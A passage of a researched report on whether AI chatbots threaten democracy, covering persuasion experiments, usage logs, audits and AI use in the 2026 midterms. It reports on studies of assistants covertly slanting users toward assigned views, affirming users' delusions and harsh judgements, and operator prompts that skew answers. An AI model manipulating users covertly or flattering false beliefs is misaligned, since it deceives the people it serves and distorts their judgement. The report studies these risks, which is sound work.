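The published version changed little. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published range as $48 to $75 and the size of the first experiment as 5,150.

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on the calculation's assumption that the advertisement keeps 1% of its experimental effect and the chatbot keeps all of it. Some difference is reasonable, since a person who types a reply must be paying some attention. But even if advertisements keep only 1%, the chatbot must keep at least 48–74% of its effect to be cheaper, depending on how the campaign recruits users. If advertisements keep 14%, as the median expert expected, an extra vote from advertising costs about $7, which is less than a vote from the chatbot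 costs even if the chatbot keeps its full effect.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbot's effect, partly because people who came through Meta engaged with it less than Prolific participants did. The Meta figures also include anyone who wrote at least one message. Counting only the 73 paid users who wrote at least two would raise the cost per vote from $53 to about $73.

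Reaching many people is also difficult. Fewer than 1% of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement wrote two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would yield 57,000 votes, and that reaching every active American on Prolific would yield only 5,500. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes. Meta and YouTube would therefore yield similar numbers of votes per million people reached (about 440 on Meta and 500 on YouTube), but the Meta figure again assumes that the chatbot keeps its full effect.

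Models have become more persuasive since then. In the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, conversations raised support for the same college policy by 20.3 percentage points immediately afterwards, compared with about 13 in the 2025 study. If the larger effect fades at the same rate, the estimated cost falls to about $31–$47 per vote.

Chatbot use has also grown. A Pew survey cited in *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots. This mainly helps whoever controls the assistants people already use, because they don't have to pay to start a conversation. A campaign would still find it nearly as hard to persuade strangers to open its own chatbot.

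### The argument from attention

Campaigns have always struggled to get people to listen, and AI may not help much with that. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and that getting attention is hard. AI makes arguments easier to produce, but it doesn't give voters more time to read them. If every campaign uses it, they will all be competing for the same limited attention.

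A conversation that shifts a person's opinion may still not change their decision. Simon compares the average shift in the *Science* experiments to that of someone who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, but still prefers white wine.

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Tadepalli finds no sign of them, including in the 2026 American midterm elections. This is good evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a shift of a percentage point or less, which would be hard to distinguish from everything else that affects an election.

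It is also unclear how long getting people's attention will remain an obstacle. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasive abilities. On that view, the experiments have tested only some of the relevant abilities, and AI could improve at the others.

The main reply to the attention argument is that an assistant people consult every day already has their attention. Tadepalli considers direct political messages and sets aside cases such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends. In their later benchmark, Chen and colleagues warn that people increasingly rely on AI for political information, and that someone who gained control of these systems could use that reliance for mass persuasion. A chatbot that people already know might also be more persuasive than the unfamiliar one that participants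 use in an experiment, and it would have many chances to persuade its users.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that reply in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant, including web search, voice and a phone app. They then emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

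Participants spent about four weeks getting used to the chatbot, with payment for tasks such as planning trips. Those who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income.
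- **Control (1,106 people):** the assistant had no such instruction.
- **One overt conversation (632 people):** participants used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had a single conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it can come up naturally in conversations about work, money or automation. AI companies might also have a motive to promote it as a response to job losses.

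Under the instruction, the assistant could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted. For example, if someone asked about automation, the assistant might mention a basic income as one possible response and briefly argue for or against it. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

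In each group, 81% of participants completed the final survey. The table compares the covert group with everyone who had used the ordinary assistant, and the overt group with the control group. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
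| Shift in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

Velez and colleagues counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a "yes" in the hypothetical vote. They chose this rule after seeing the data, but the gap between the two methods is large on every measure.

The covert effect is barely statistically significant. The researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, which detects only movement in the intended direction, and the two-sided 95% interval starts almost exactly at zero. They also asked one question about basic income each week and detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys.

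### Why the covert effect was so small

The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested topics for conversation. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that share without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

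Failure to reach people explains less of the result than the attention argument might suggest. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation that argued the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people it reached, which is a fifth of the overt effect. So missing about half the audience accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap between the overt and hidden effects, and the weaker effect on the people reached accounts for a factor of about five.

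Brevity is one likely reason for that weakness. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an overt one. So few words leave little room for the many facts that seem to make AI persuasive.

Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert mentions were weeks old by the time of the survey. The covert effect was 0.10 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.06 SD among those with an opening in the previous week. This suggests that the effect faded quickly, though people who had recently discussed money or work may have differed in other ways. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so they can't say how much of the overt effect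 lasted.

More mentions did not clearly increase the effect. Velez and colleagues replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings there would be. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations during the experiment, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they moved no further. Repetition could still matter, because if each conversation added the same amount, the groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

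An earlier test on the same platform had a much larger effect. In the weeks before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant and randomly gave it a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to present both sides. The one-sided instruction shifted opinion by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one, about five times the covert effect on basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was no longer detectable after about nine weeks.

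Velez and colleagues treat this test as similar to overt persuasion because they had directed people to the topic, but the assistant's aim was still hidden. The test therefore suggests that secrecy is not the main obstacle to persuasion. A hidden slant can have a substantial effect when the conversation is about the subject, but it has a much smaller effect when the assistant has to bring the subject into a conversation about something else.

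### Would users notice and leave?

A company that tried to persuade its users more forcefully could lose them. Velez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. An assistant that raises a subject this often and this clumsily will attract attention.

Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group rated the assistant slightly higher than the control group did on being biased and on trying to persuade them, by about 0.12–0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.13–0.14 points. The overt chatbot's effect on perceived persuasion was about 12 times as large as the covert one's, measured in standard deviations.

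To test whether more forceful persuasion would also make the assistant less appealing, the researchers replayed 437 opening messages from the covert conversations, this time giving the assistant the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the covert reply higher in 67% of cases.

Whether users would leave is less clear. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the assistant about as much. But participants were paid to use it, so the experiment couldn't show what they would do without pay. Leaving would also do little to protect users if competing assistants had the same slant, or if users sensed something was wrong but couldn't tell what.

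### How far the result carries

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies, and that a company would need to persuade people openly to have much effect. The experiment is good evidence that adding brief remarks about one policy to unrelated conversations is a poor way to change public opinion. It provides less evidence about an assistant that gives slanted answers to people who ask about the policy, and the social media test suggests that those answers could have a larger effect.

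The study also tested only one policy. Opinions on a more familiar or divisive issue would probably be harder to change, but people would also be more likely to bring it up. In the months before a pension referendum, for example, voters might ask an assistant what the change would mean for them, so the assistant wouldn't have to raise the subject. A company could also slant answers on many issues in the same political direction, though Velez and colleagues point out that this would give outsiders more chances to detect the slant.

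Eight weeks is long for an experiment but short compared with the years that someone might use an assistant. Much of the exposure came in the last three weeks, after the researchers added the news story and suggested topics. The flat weekly results are therefore weak evidence about what years of regular mentions would do. Most participants had also used the assistant for only about a month when the persuasion began, and had agreed to take part after being warned that they might see persuasive information. But paying people to have ten conversations a week probably created more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would.

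Participants could still read the news, talk to friends and use other chatbots, any of which could contradict the assistant. This is realistic if one company slants its product, but less so if several leading assistants share a bias. The experiment also could not measure how opinions might spread from users to other people, as they do in the network model of AI-edited posts.

Even the small effect could matter in a close vote. Suppose the pension referendum has 10 million voters, 4 million of whom use an assistant that covertly favours "yes", and half of those users don't already support the change. If the covert remarks win over 1% of these 2 million people, "yes" gains 20,000 votes. At the top of the confidence interval it gains 74,000, and at the bottom it gains none.

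The assistant could gain the same 20,000 votes by having longer conversations on the subject with far fewer people. If each conversation raised the chance of a vote for the change by 21 percentage points, about 95,000 conversations would be enough, provided they took place just before polling day with people who don't yet support the change. That is fewer than one in 20 of the 2 million users whom the assistant could win over.

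## What deployed assistants do in political conversations

A hidden slant had little effect in the eight-week field experiment, where the assistant had to bring up the subject itself, but a similar slant had more effect when people were already discussing it. The risk from everyday assistants therefore depends on how often people ask them about politics and what answers they get. Researchers can study this by analysing conversation logs, surveying users, or auditing an assistant with questions of their own.

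### What people ask for

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in only 3.9% of 4.30 million chatbot conversations from three public collections.

| Collection | How conversations entered it | Period | Conversations | Political share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People used a public ChatGPT service after agreeing to the release of their chats | April 2023 – July 2025 | 3,176,122 | 3.3% |
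| LMSYS-Chat | People tried out models on a free comparison site | April – August 2023 | 991,075 | 3.9% |
| ShareChat | Users made a chat public through a share link | April 2023 – October 2025 | 129,337 | 18.7% |

None of these datasets is a representative sample of citizens, or even of chatbot users. People who know researchers may publish their chats could take sensitive questions elsewhere. Visitors to a site for comparing models may be testing them rather than seeking help. People share conversations they think others will want to read, which probably explains why the proportion of political conversations in ShareChat is more than five times that in WildChat. WildChat supplies about three quarters of the conversations, so the overall figure of 3.9% mostly reflects its users.

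Zu also defines politics broadly, to include courts, wars, taxes and help with government forms. Elections and voting account for only 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or about one in 630 of all its conversations. But OpenAI reported about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, and if only 1% of them were political, that would be 180 million a week.

Most political requests were practical. About 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing, and 12% for a summary, translation or other work on a document. Only 9% expressed an opinion or argued a point, so the typical user isn't debating with the assistant. Someone who asks how the pension formula works may not have taken a side yet and has little reason to expect persuasion. The writing requests matter too, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models can slant a text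 while editing it.

Political content was also more common in long conversations. In WildChat, it appeared in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. The difference is partly because a single political message was enough for a conversation to count as political, and longer conversations have more chances to include one. Still, the figures suggest that some people discuss politics in exchanges about as long as those in the persuasion experiments.

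The share also varied by region, from 2.3% of WildChat conversations in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. Zu suggests that people may turn to AI where other political information is scarce, censored or distrusted. Alternatively, people who use these services in poorer countries may be unusually interested in politics.

Zu then examined what changed when the Associated Press called the 2024 American presidential election for Donald Trump on 6 November. Zu fitted one trend to WildChat conversations before the call and another to those after it, and measured the jump between them.

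| Change when the result was called (percentage points) | US users | Users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations that were political | +3.9 | +1.0 |
| Share of political conversations in which the user took a position | +8.5 | No clear change |
| Share of political conversations with emotionally charged language | +6.4 | No clear change |

Americans also became more likely to take a position in political conversations that weren't about the election, again by about 8.5 points. How much political conversations increased depends on how one defines politics, but the changes in tone remained under other definitions and with a second classifier. These changes probably began some hours before the election was called, as the results came in.

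Private conversations with an AI can become partisan very quickly. But people had already voted before this change, so it can't show whether chatbots affected the election. Zu also classified only what users wrote, so the study measures demand for political help and can't show whether the replies leaned to one side or changed anyone's mind.

### When users hand over their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined the replies as well. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. The lead researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, so they had access to conversations that outsiders can't see. To protect privacy, Claude models classified and summarised the transcripts.

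Sharma and colleagues study what they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it leads them to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In their political example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly tell them that the land is scrub, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

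A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. They separately looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

| Kind of distortion | What counted as severe | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
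| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that has 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

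Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software. Society and culture is the closest category to politics, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for political conversations.

Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing with what users already believed than by making things up, which it rarely did. In one group of conversations, users described ordinary events as evidence that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were plotting against them, and Claude told them they were right. In another, users asked Claude to judge public figures, institutions and people they knew, and accepted its harsh verdicts.

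This seems to reinforce existing beliefs more than it favours one side. In the pension debate, it would tend to make both camps more certain of their views.

The problem seems to have grown, though the evidence is weaker. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

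The new models may have contributed, but changes in who gives ratings and what they rate may have too. For example, if a better model makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will send a thumbs down about broken code, and troubling personal conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining thumbs-down ratings.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't realised it was false. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of distorted actions or value judgements, and those signs often included regret.

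A company that trained its assistant to earn more approval could therefore make it worse for its users. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. They used 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, and found that choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common such replies were. The scores therefore didn't favour the behaviour, as users' ratings might have, but they didn't discourage it either.

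The rates are approximate. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale Claude could still often have confused moderate cases with severe ones. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so the confirmed cases exclude anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it to Claude, and are probably an undercount. Other assistants have different users and behave differently, so their rates could be quite different.

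### How many voters ask a chatbot

Surveys can cover people whose chatbot conversations researchers never see. Just after the British general election of July 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks.

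The same survey produced a lower figure when respondents chose from a list of sources they had used for political news. Only 9% chose AI chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media. Some people evidently ask a chatbot about politics without thinking of it as a news source. An assessor who used only the list question would miss about three in ten of the people who ask chatbots about politics.

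The figures are similar in the United States, where recent surveys put the share of people who use chatbots to learn about elections at 10–15%, according to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% planned to get political information from a chatbot, though some may not have followed through. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan to do so. caucusai, which reported the poll in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, expected many more people to see AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results.

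General use is higher. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report from ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. None of these figures includes people who read an article or a friend's post that an assistant helped to write.

Surveys are less useful for measuring how the answers affected people. Of the British voters who had used chatbots for political information, 87% considered them accurate, 62% considered them politically neutral, and about half felt that chatbots had influenced their perspective. But most participants in the biased-autocomplete experiments didn't notice the bias or the change in their own opinions. Users' reports that they noticed no slant are therefore evidence that they trust the assistant, but only weak evidence that it was neutral.

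### Whether voters end up better informed

Assistants can also help people understand politics, so an assessment that counted only harms would be one-sided. Luettgau and colleagues tested for this benefit in randomised trials with 2,858 British participants.

In the main trial, people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four subjects using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

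| Change in agreement after research | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| False statements | −0.18 | −0.10 |

The chatbot and search groups both became slightly better informed, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users. Research made people slightly more favourable to progressive views, equally so with both tools. Without the search group for comparison, a critic could easily have blamed that shift on biased AI.

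A further trial compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions told to be persuasive or to agree with the user. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. This seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments, in which the same model moved people's views substantially. One likely reason is that the persuasive version supported a side chosen at random, so its effects towards and away from the truth could cancel out in the average. They would not cancel out if a company slanted every answer in the same direction, so the trial gives little reassurance about deliberate bias.

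UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concluded that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That is fair for the well-documented national issues in the trial, but the trial covered short sessions in one country with models from 2024, most of which had no web access. Many search engines also now put an AI-written summary above their results, so the alternative to a chatbot is often another AI.

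A purpose-built tool may do more good than a general assistant. During the 2024 American campaign, a team at Stanford built an AI voter guide that drew on the non-partisan reference site Ballotpedia and tested it on 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Compared with other prospective voters, people who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility towards the other party and a closer match between their policy preferences and their chosen candidates.

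### Wrong answers about how to vote

Questions about voting rules are harder for a model to answer than questions about national policy, which thousands of web pages discuss. In the United States, registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ by state, county or precinct, and they change between elections. An answer based on the wrong year or the wrong state can be useless.

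Auditors found many such mistakes in 2026. In May, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The day before the November midterms, Wilkins reported in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) that leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides.

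The States United Democracy Center reports in *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time. Its full report, *AI and Elections*, also cites a study, commissioned by The New York Times, that found Google's AI summaries often gave answers without adequate support.

These percentages measure different things and can't be averaged. The 48% is the highest error rate in its review, not the typical one. Forum AI also reported that chatbots failed on 90% of election questions, but that figure combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so an answer with every fact right could still fail. Multiplying the 36% by the 13–15% of voters who ask chatbots about politics also wouldn't give the share of the electorate that was misled. Auditors choose questions to cover a subject or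 find weaknesses, and voters may mostly ask easier ones. Many voters may also check a deadline before relying on it.

An assistant that gives voters the wrong deadline can affect a result without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 1.3 million of the 10 million voters in the pension referendum consult an assistant, and 1% of them miss the vote because of a wrong answer. That removes 13,000 votes. If they would have split evenly, the margin doesn't change. But suppose 60% would have voted "no", perhaps because younger people use assistants more and oppose the change. Then an error that appears neutral shifts the margin by 2,600 votes towards "yes", although nobody has manipulated these voters.

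Audits also go out of date. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers who analysed 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 American election found that the models' associations between candidates and personal traits shifted over time. A single audit before a campaign begins could therefore miss a change in an assistant that describes two candidates evenly in July but not in October.

### The instruction behind Grok's slant on abortion

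Factual errors are easier to score than slant, because someone can look up a fact such as a deadline. To measure slant, Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", the feature on X that uses Grok to add context to other people's posts. X had published the instructions it gives to Grok, so the researchers could recreate the feature through the paid interface offered by Grok's developer.

The researchers chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and had Grok write three sentences of context for each. They did this five times, for a total of 1,170 sentences. A GPT-5.4 model then labeled each sentence as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

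When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's sentences supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most sentences supported its position and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a range of 9 to 38 points.

To find the cause, they removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Most of the slant came from the third, an instruction for Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions.) It widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the researchers found no statistically significant bias. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have foreseen this effect.

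The result shows that an operator can easily change the direction of a model's slant without retraining the model. When Gemma and GPT-5.6 Luna edited abortion posts, the reversals mostly went the other way, towards support for abortion. A government that had tested only the underlying model would have missed the effect of X's instruction.

The audit covers one subject and 78 posts, and the live feature may not behave exactly like the recreated one. The audit also can't show how many people pressed the button, read the explanation or believed it. The accompanying mathematical model of opinion assumes those steps rather than measuring them. Outsiders can trace a slant to a particular line of a company's instructions this way only if the company publishes them or someone leaks them.

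### State narratives and the language of the question

A model can also reflect the views of its developer's home government. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested for this by asking models politically sensitive questions about China. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the American models were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

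The ratio alone doesn't show how common the problem is, since 4% against 1% and 80% against 20% are both four to one. A later evaluation of another model gives percentages. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four languages. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The question set had changed since the DeepSeek report, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

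An audit in English alone would have missed most of this. Chinese-speaking citizens of Canada or Australia could get noticeably different answers from the same model than their neighbours do. A country with several widely spoken languages would have to test models in each of them.

The US government chose to look for Chinese official claims, and the United States is China's main rival in AI. That doesn't make the results wrong, but other countries would also want to test American models for American official claims, and every model for the claims of whichever neighbour worries them most.

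CAISI found that a month after Kimi K2 Thinking's release, developers had downloaded it only a tenth as often as DeepSeek's R1 at the same stage. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people read a model's answers, though, because a company can download a model once and use it to answer millions of people, who may never learn which model wrote the reply.

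## Election campaigns and covert influence operations

X's instruction to Grok may have slanted its answers by accident, but campaigns and covert operators use AI to influence people on purpose. These groups usually have to reach people who never asked for their views.

An early case was a fake recording of President Joe Biden's voice, which a political consultant sent to voters in automated phone calls in January 2024. The recording cost $1 to make, according to Poynter (2024), and the consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated the tactic in that election. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about people eating pets and about federal aid after two hurricanes, did not spread because of AI.

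### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Advertisers spent at least $187 million showing AI-made advertisements before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts this at more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 elections, which implies that the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000.

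The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-generated ads through the year. By May it had found 33, with spending of at least $19.7 million, or about 1% of what advertisers had spent on races for Congress and governor by then (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). The total rose to 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), and to 220 ads and $137 million by mid-October (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

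These totals are undercounts. The researchers looked for news reports about AI ads, for disclaimers and for images that seemed artificial. But *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a report that found no disclosure on more than 70% of AI campaign videos. All three searches would probably miss an ad with real footage and a script by ChatGPT. However, the totals include the full cost of showing ads that AI only enhanced, so they don't measure how much AI contributed to the persuasion.

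About nine-tenths of the money was Republican. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives 88% of spending in October, and Tadepalli gives about 90% for the whole campaign. (Deck applies the 90% to the number of ads instead.)

Advertisers used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). In Texas, the Republican group Citizens for Sanity spent six figures on a campaign featuring a lifelike copy of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, singing a parody song in a dress. In another of the group's ads, described by PolitiFact, the copy calls Jesus "a radical feminist". Talarico won by about 12 points.

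According to Tadepalli, campaigns acknowledged that the AI ads hadn't been very effective. The admission is more credible because people who have spent millions on something have a reason to call it a success. But campaigns rarely have a control group, so they can't easily know what would have happened without the ads, and losing campaigns tend to look for something to blame.

### Chatbots that text voters

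Text messaging is closer to the persuasion experiments, because the voter can reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that give a chatbot approved material and let it hold thousands of text conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used such a chatbot in his campaign, although he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

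Tadepalli cites the response rates from one campaign, and NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gives those of a company that sells such a service.

| | One campaign | Texting company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who replied | 1.7% | 5–10% |
| Share of those who had a long exchange | 10–20% (an hour or more) | 10–20% (ten or more texts) |
| Long exchanges per million people texted | 1,700–3,400 | 5,000–20,000 |

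The company has an incentive to report high figures. It also reported that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000–30,000 conversations, or about 1 per 100 texts, which is near the middle of its range.

If the "yes" campaign in the pension referendum texted all 10 million voters and got the lower response rate, it would have 17,000–34,000 long exchanges. If each raised the chance of a "yes" vote by 21 percentage points, as a single overt conversation did in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the campaign would gain roughly 3,600–7,100 votes. Shorter exchanges might add a few more. The estimate is generous because the researchers paid the experiment's participants, all of whom started out on the other side.

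Ordinary text messages might affect elections more than the chatbot does. Northeastern Global News describes a study in which texts that used no AI raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points. That is 2,500 extra voters for every million people texted, compared with 360–710 votes from the chatbot's long exchanges. A campaign that knows who its supporters are could gain more by reminding them to vote than by trying to persuade everyone else.

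Besides trying to persuade voters, these chatbots record what each one cares about, and NPR reports that campaigns use this information to shape later messages. Response rates don't measure that benefit. Some people in the industry expect the technology to be revolutionary, while others regard political texts as an annoyance that AI won't fix.

### What the polling error can show

Tadepalli uses election results to test whether AI messages persuaded voters. If they had changed many minds late in the campaign, the party that sent most of them should have done better than its polls. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

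Morris (2026) found in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats beat their polling averages for the final three weeks by an average of 3.5 points, compared with a typical error of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. Stevenson (2026) calculated in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* that Talarico beat his polling average in Texas by 9.5 points.

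However, a poll already includes the effect of everything voters saw before answering it. Citizens for Sanity released its Talarico ads almost six months before the election. If they had lowered his support by 3 points and the loss had lasted, the final polls would have shown it, and the gap between the polls and the result would have been the same. Wesleyan had counted nearly three-quarters of the $187 million by mid-October, about when the period covered by the final polling averages began. Comparing those averages with the result therefore tests only the effect of ads from the last few weeks.

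Polls can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Morris attributes most of the error to turnout models, which pollsters use to estimate which respondents will vote. In Morris's own surveys, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. Polls of the national House vote had Democrats ahead by only about 9 points, and the models that relied most on people's voting history seem to have done worst. If this is right, pollsters reached a fair sample of the public but gave too much weight to the wrong people. That error would have hidden a small swing to either party.

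Republicans also spent more on Senate advertising of every kind for much of the autumn. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports that the Republican side spent $267 million between 28 September and 11 October, and the Democratic side $196 million. By Tadepalli's reasoning, the polling error would count against ordinary advertisements as much as against AI ones.

Morris's data allow a better test. In a poll from 13–19 October, 9% of the people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and were certain to vote again supported Democrats. In a survey of people who did vote, the figure was 7%. The 2-point difference is within the margin of error, and a large late swing back to the Republicans would have produced a bigger drop. AI ads are therefore unlikely to have moved many of these voters in the final weeks, though these surveys could not detect a shift of a point or so.

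This evidence doesn't test AI conversations, which, unlike a 30-second attack ad, can answer objections and keep adding facts. It also isn't clear that Republicans were the main users of these conversations. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a group aligned with the Democrats hired a company to send AI texts to more than 1 million voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. If AI conversations did help anyone in 2026, they could have helped the party that beat its polls.

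### How far covert operations spread

An election campaign usually has to put its name on its advertisements, while a covert influence operation hides who is behind it, for example by posing as ordinary citizens or independent journalists. The operation's own count of posts or followers is a poor measure of success, because fake accounts can follow and praise one another.

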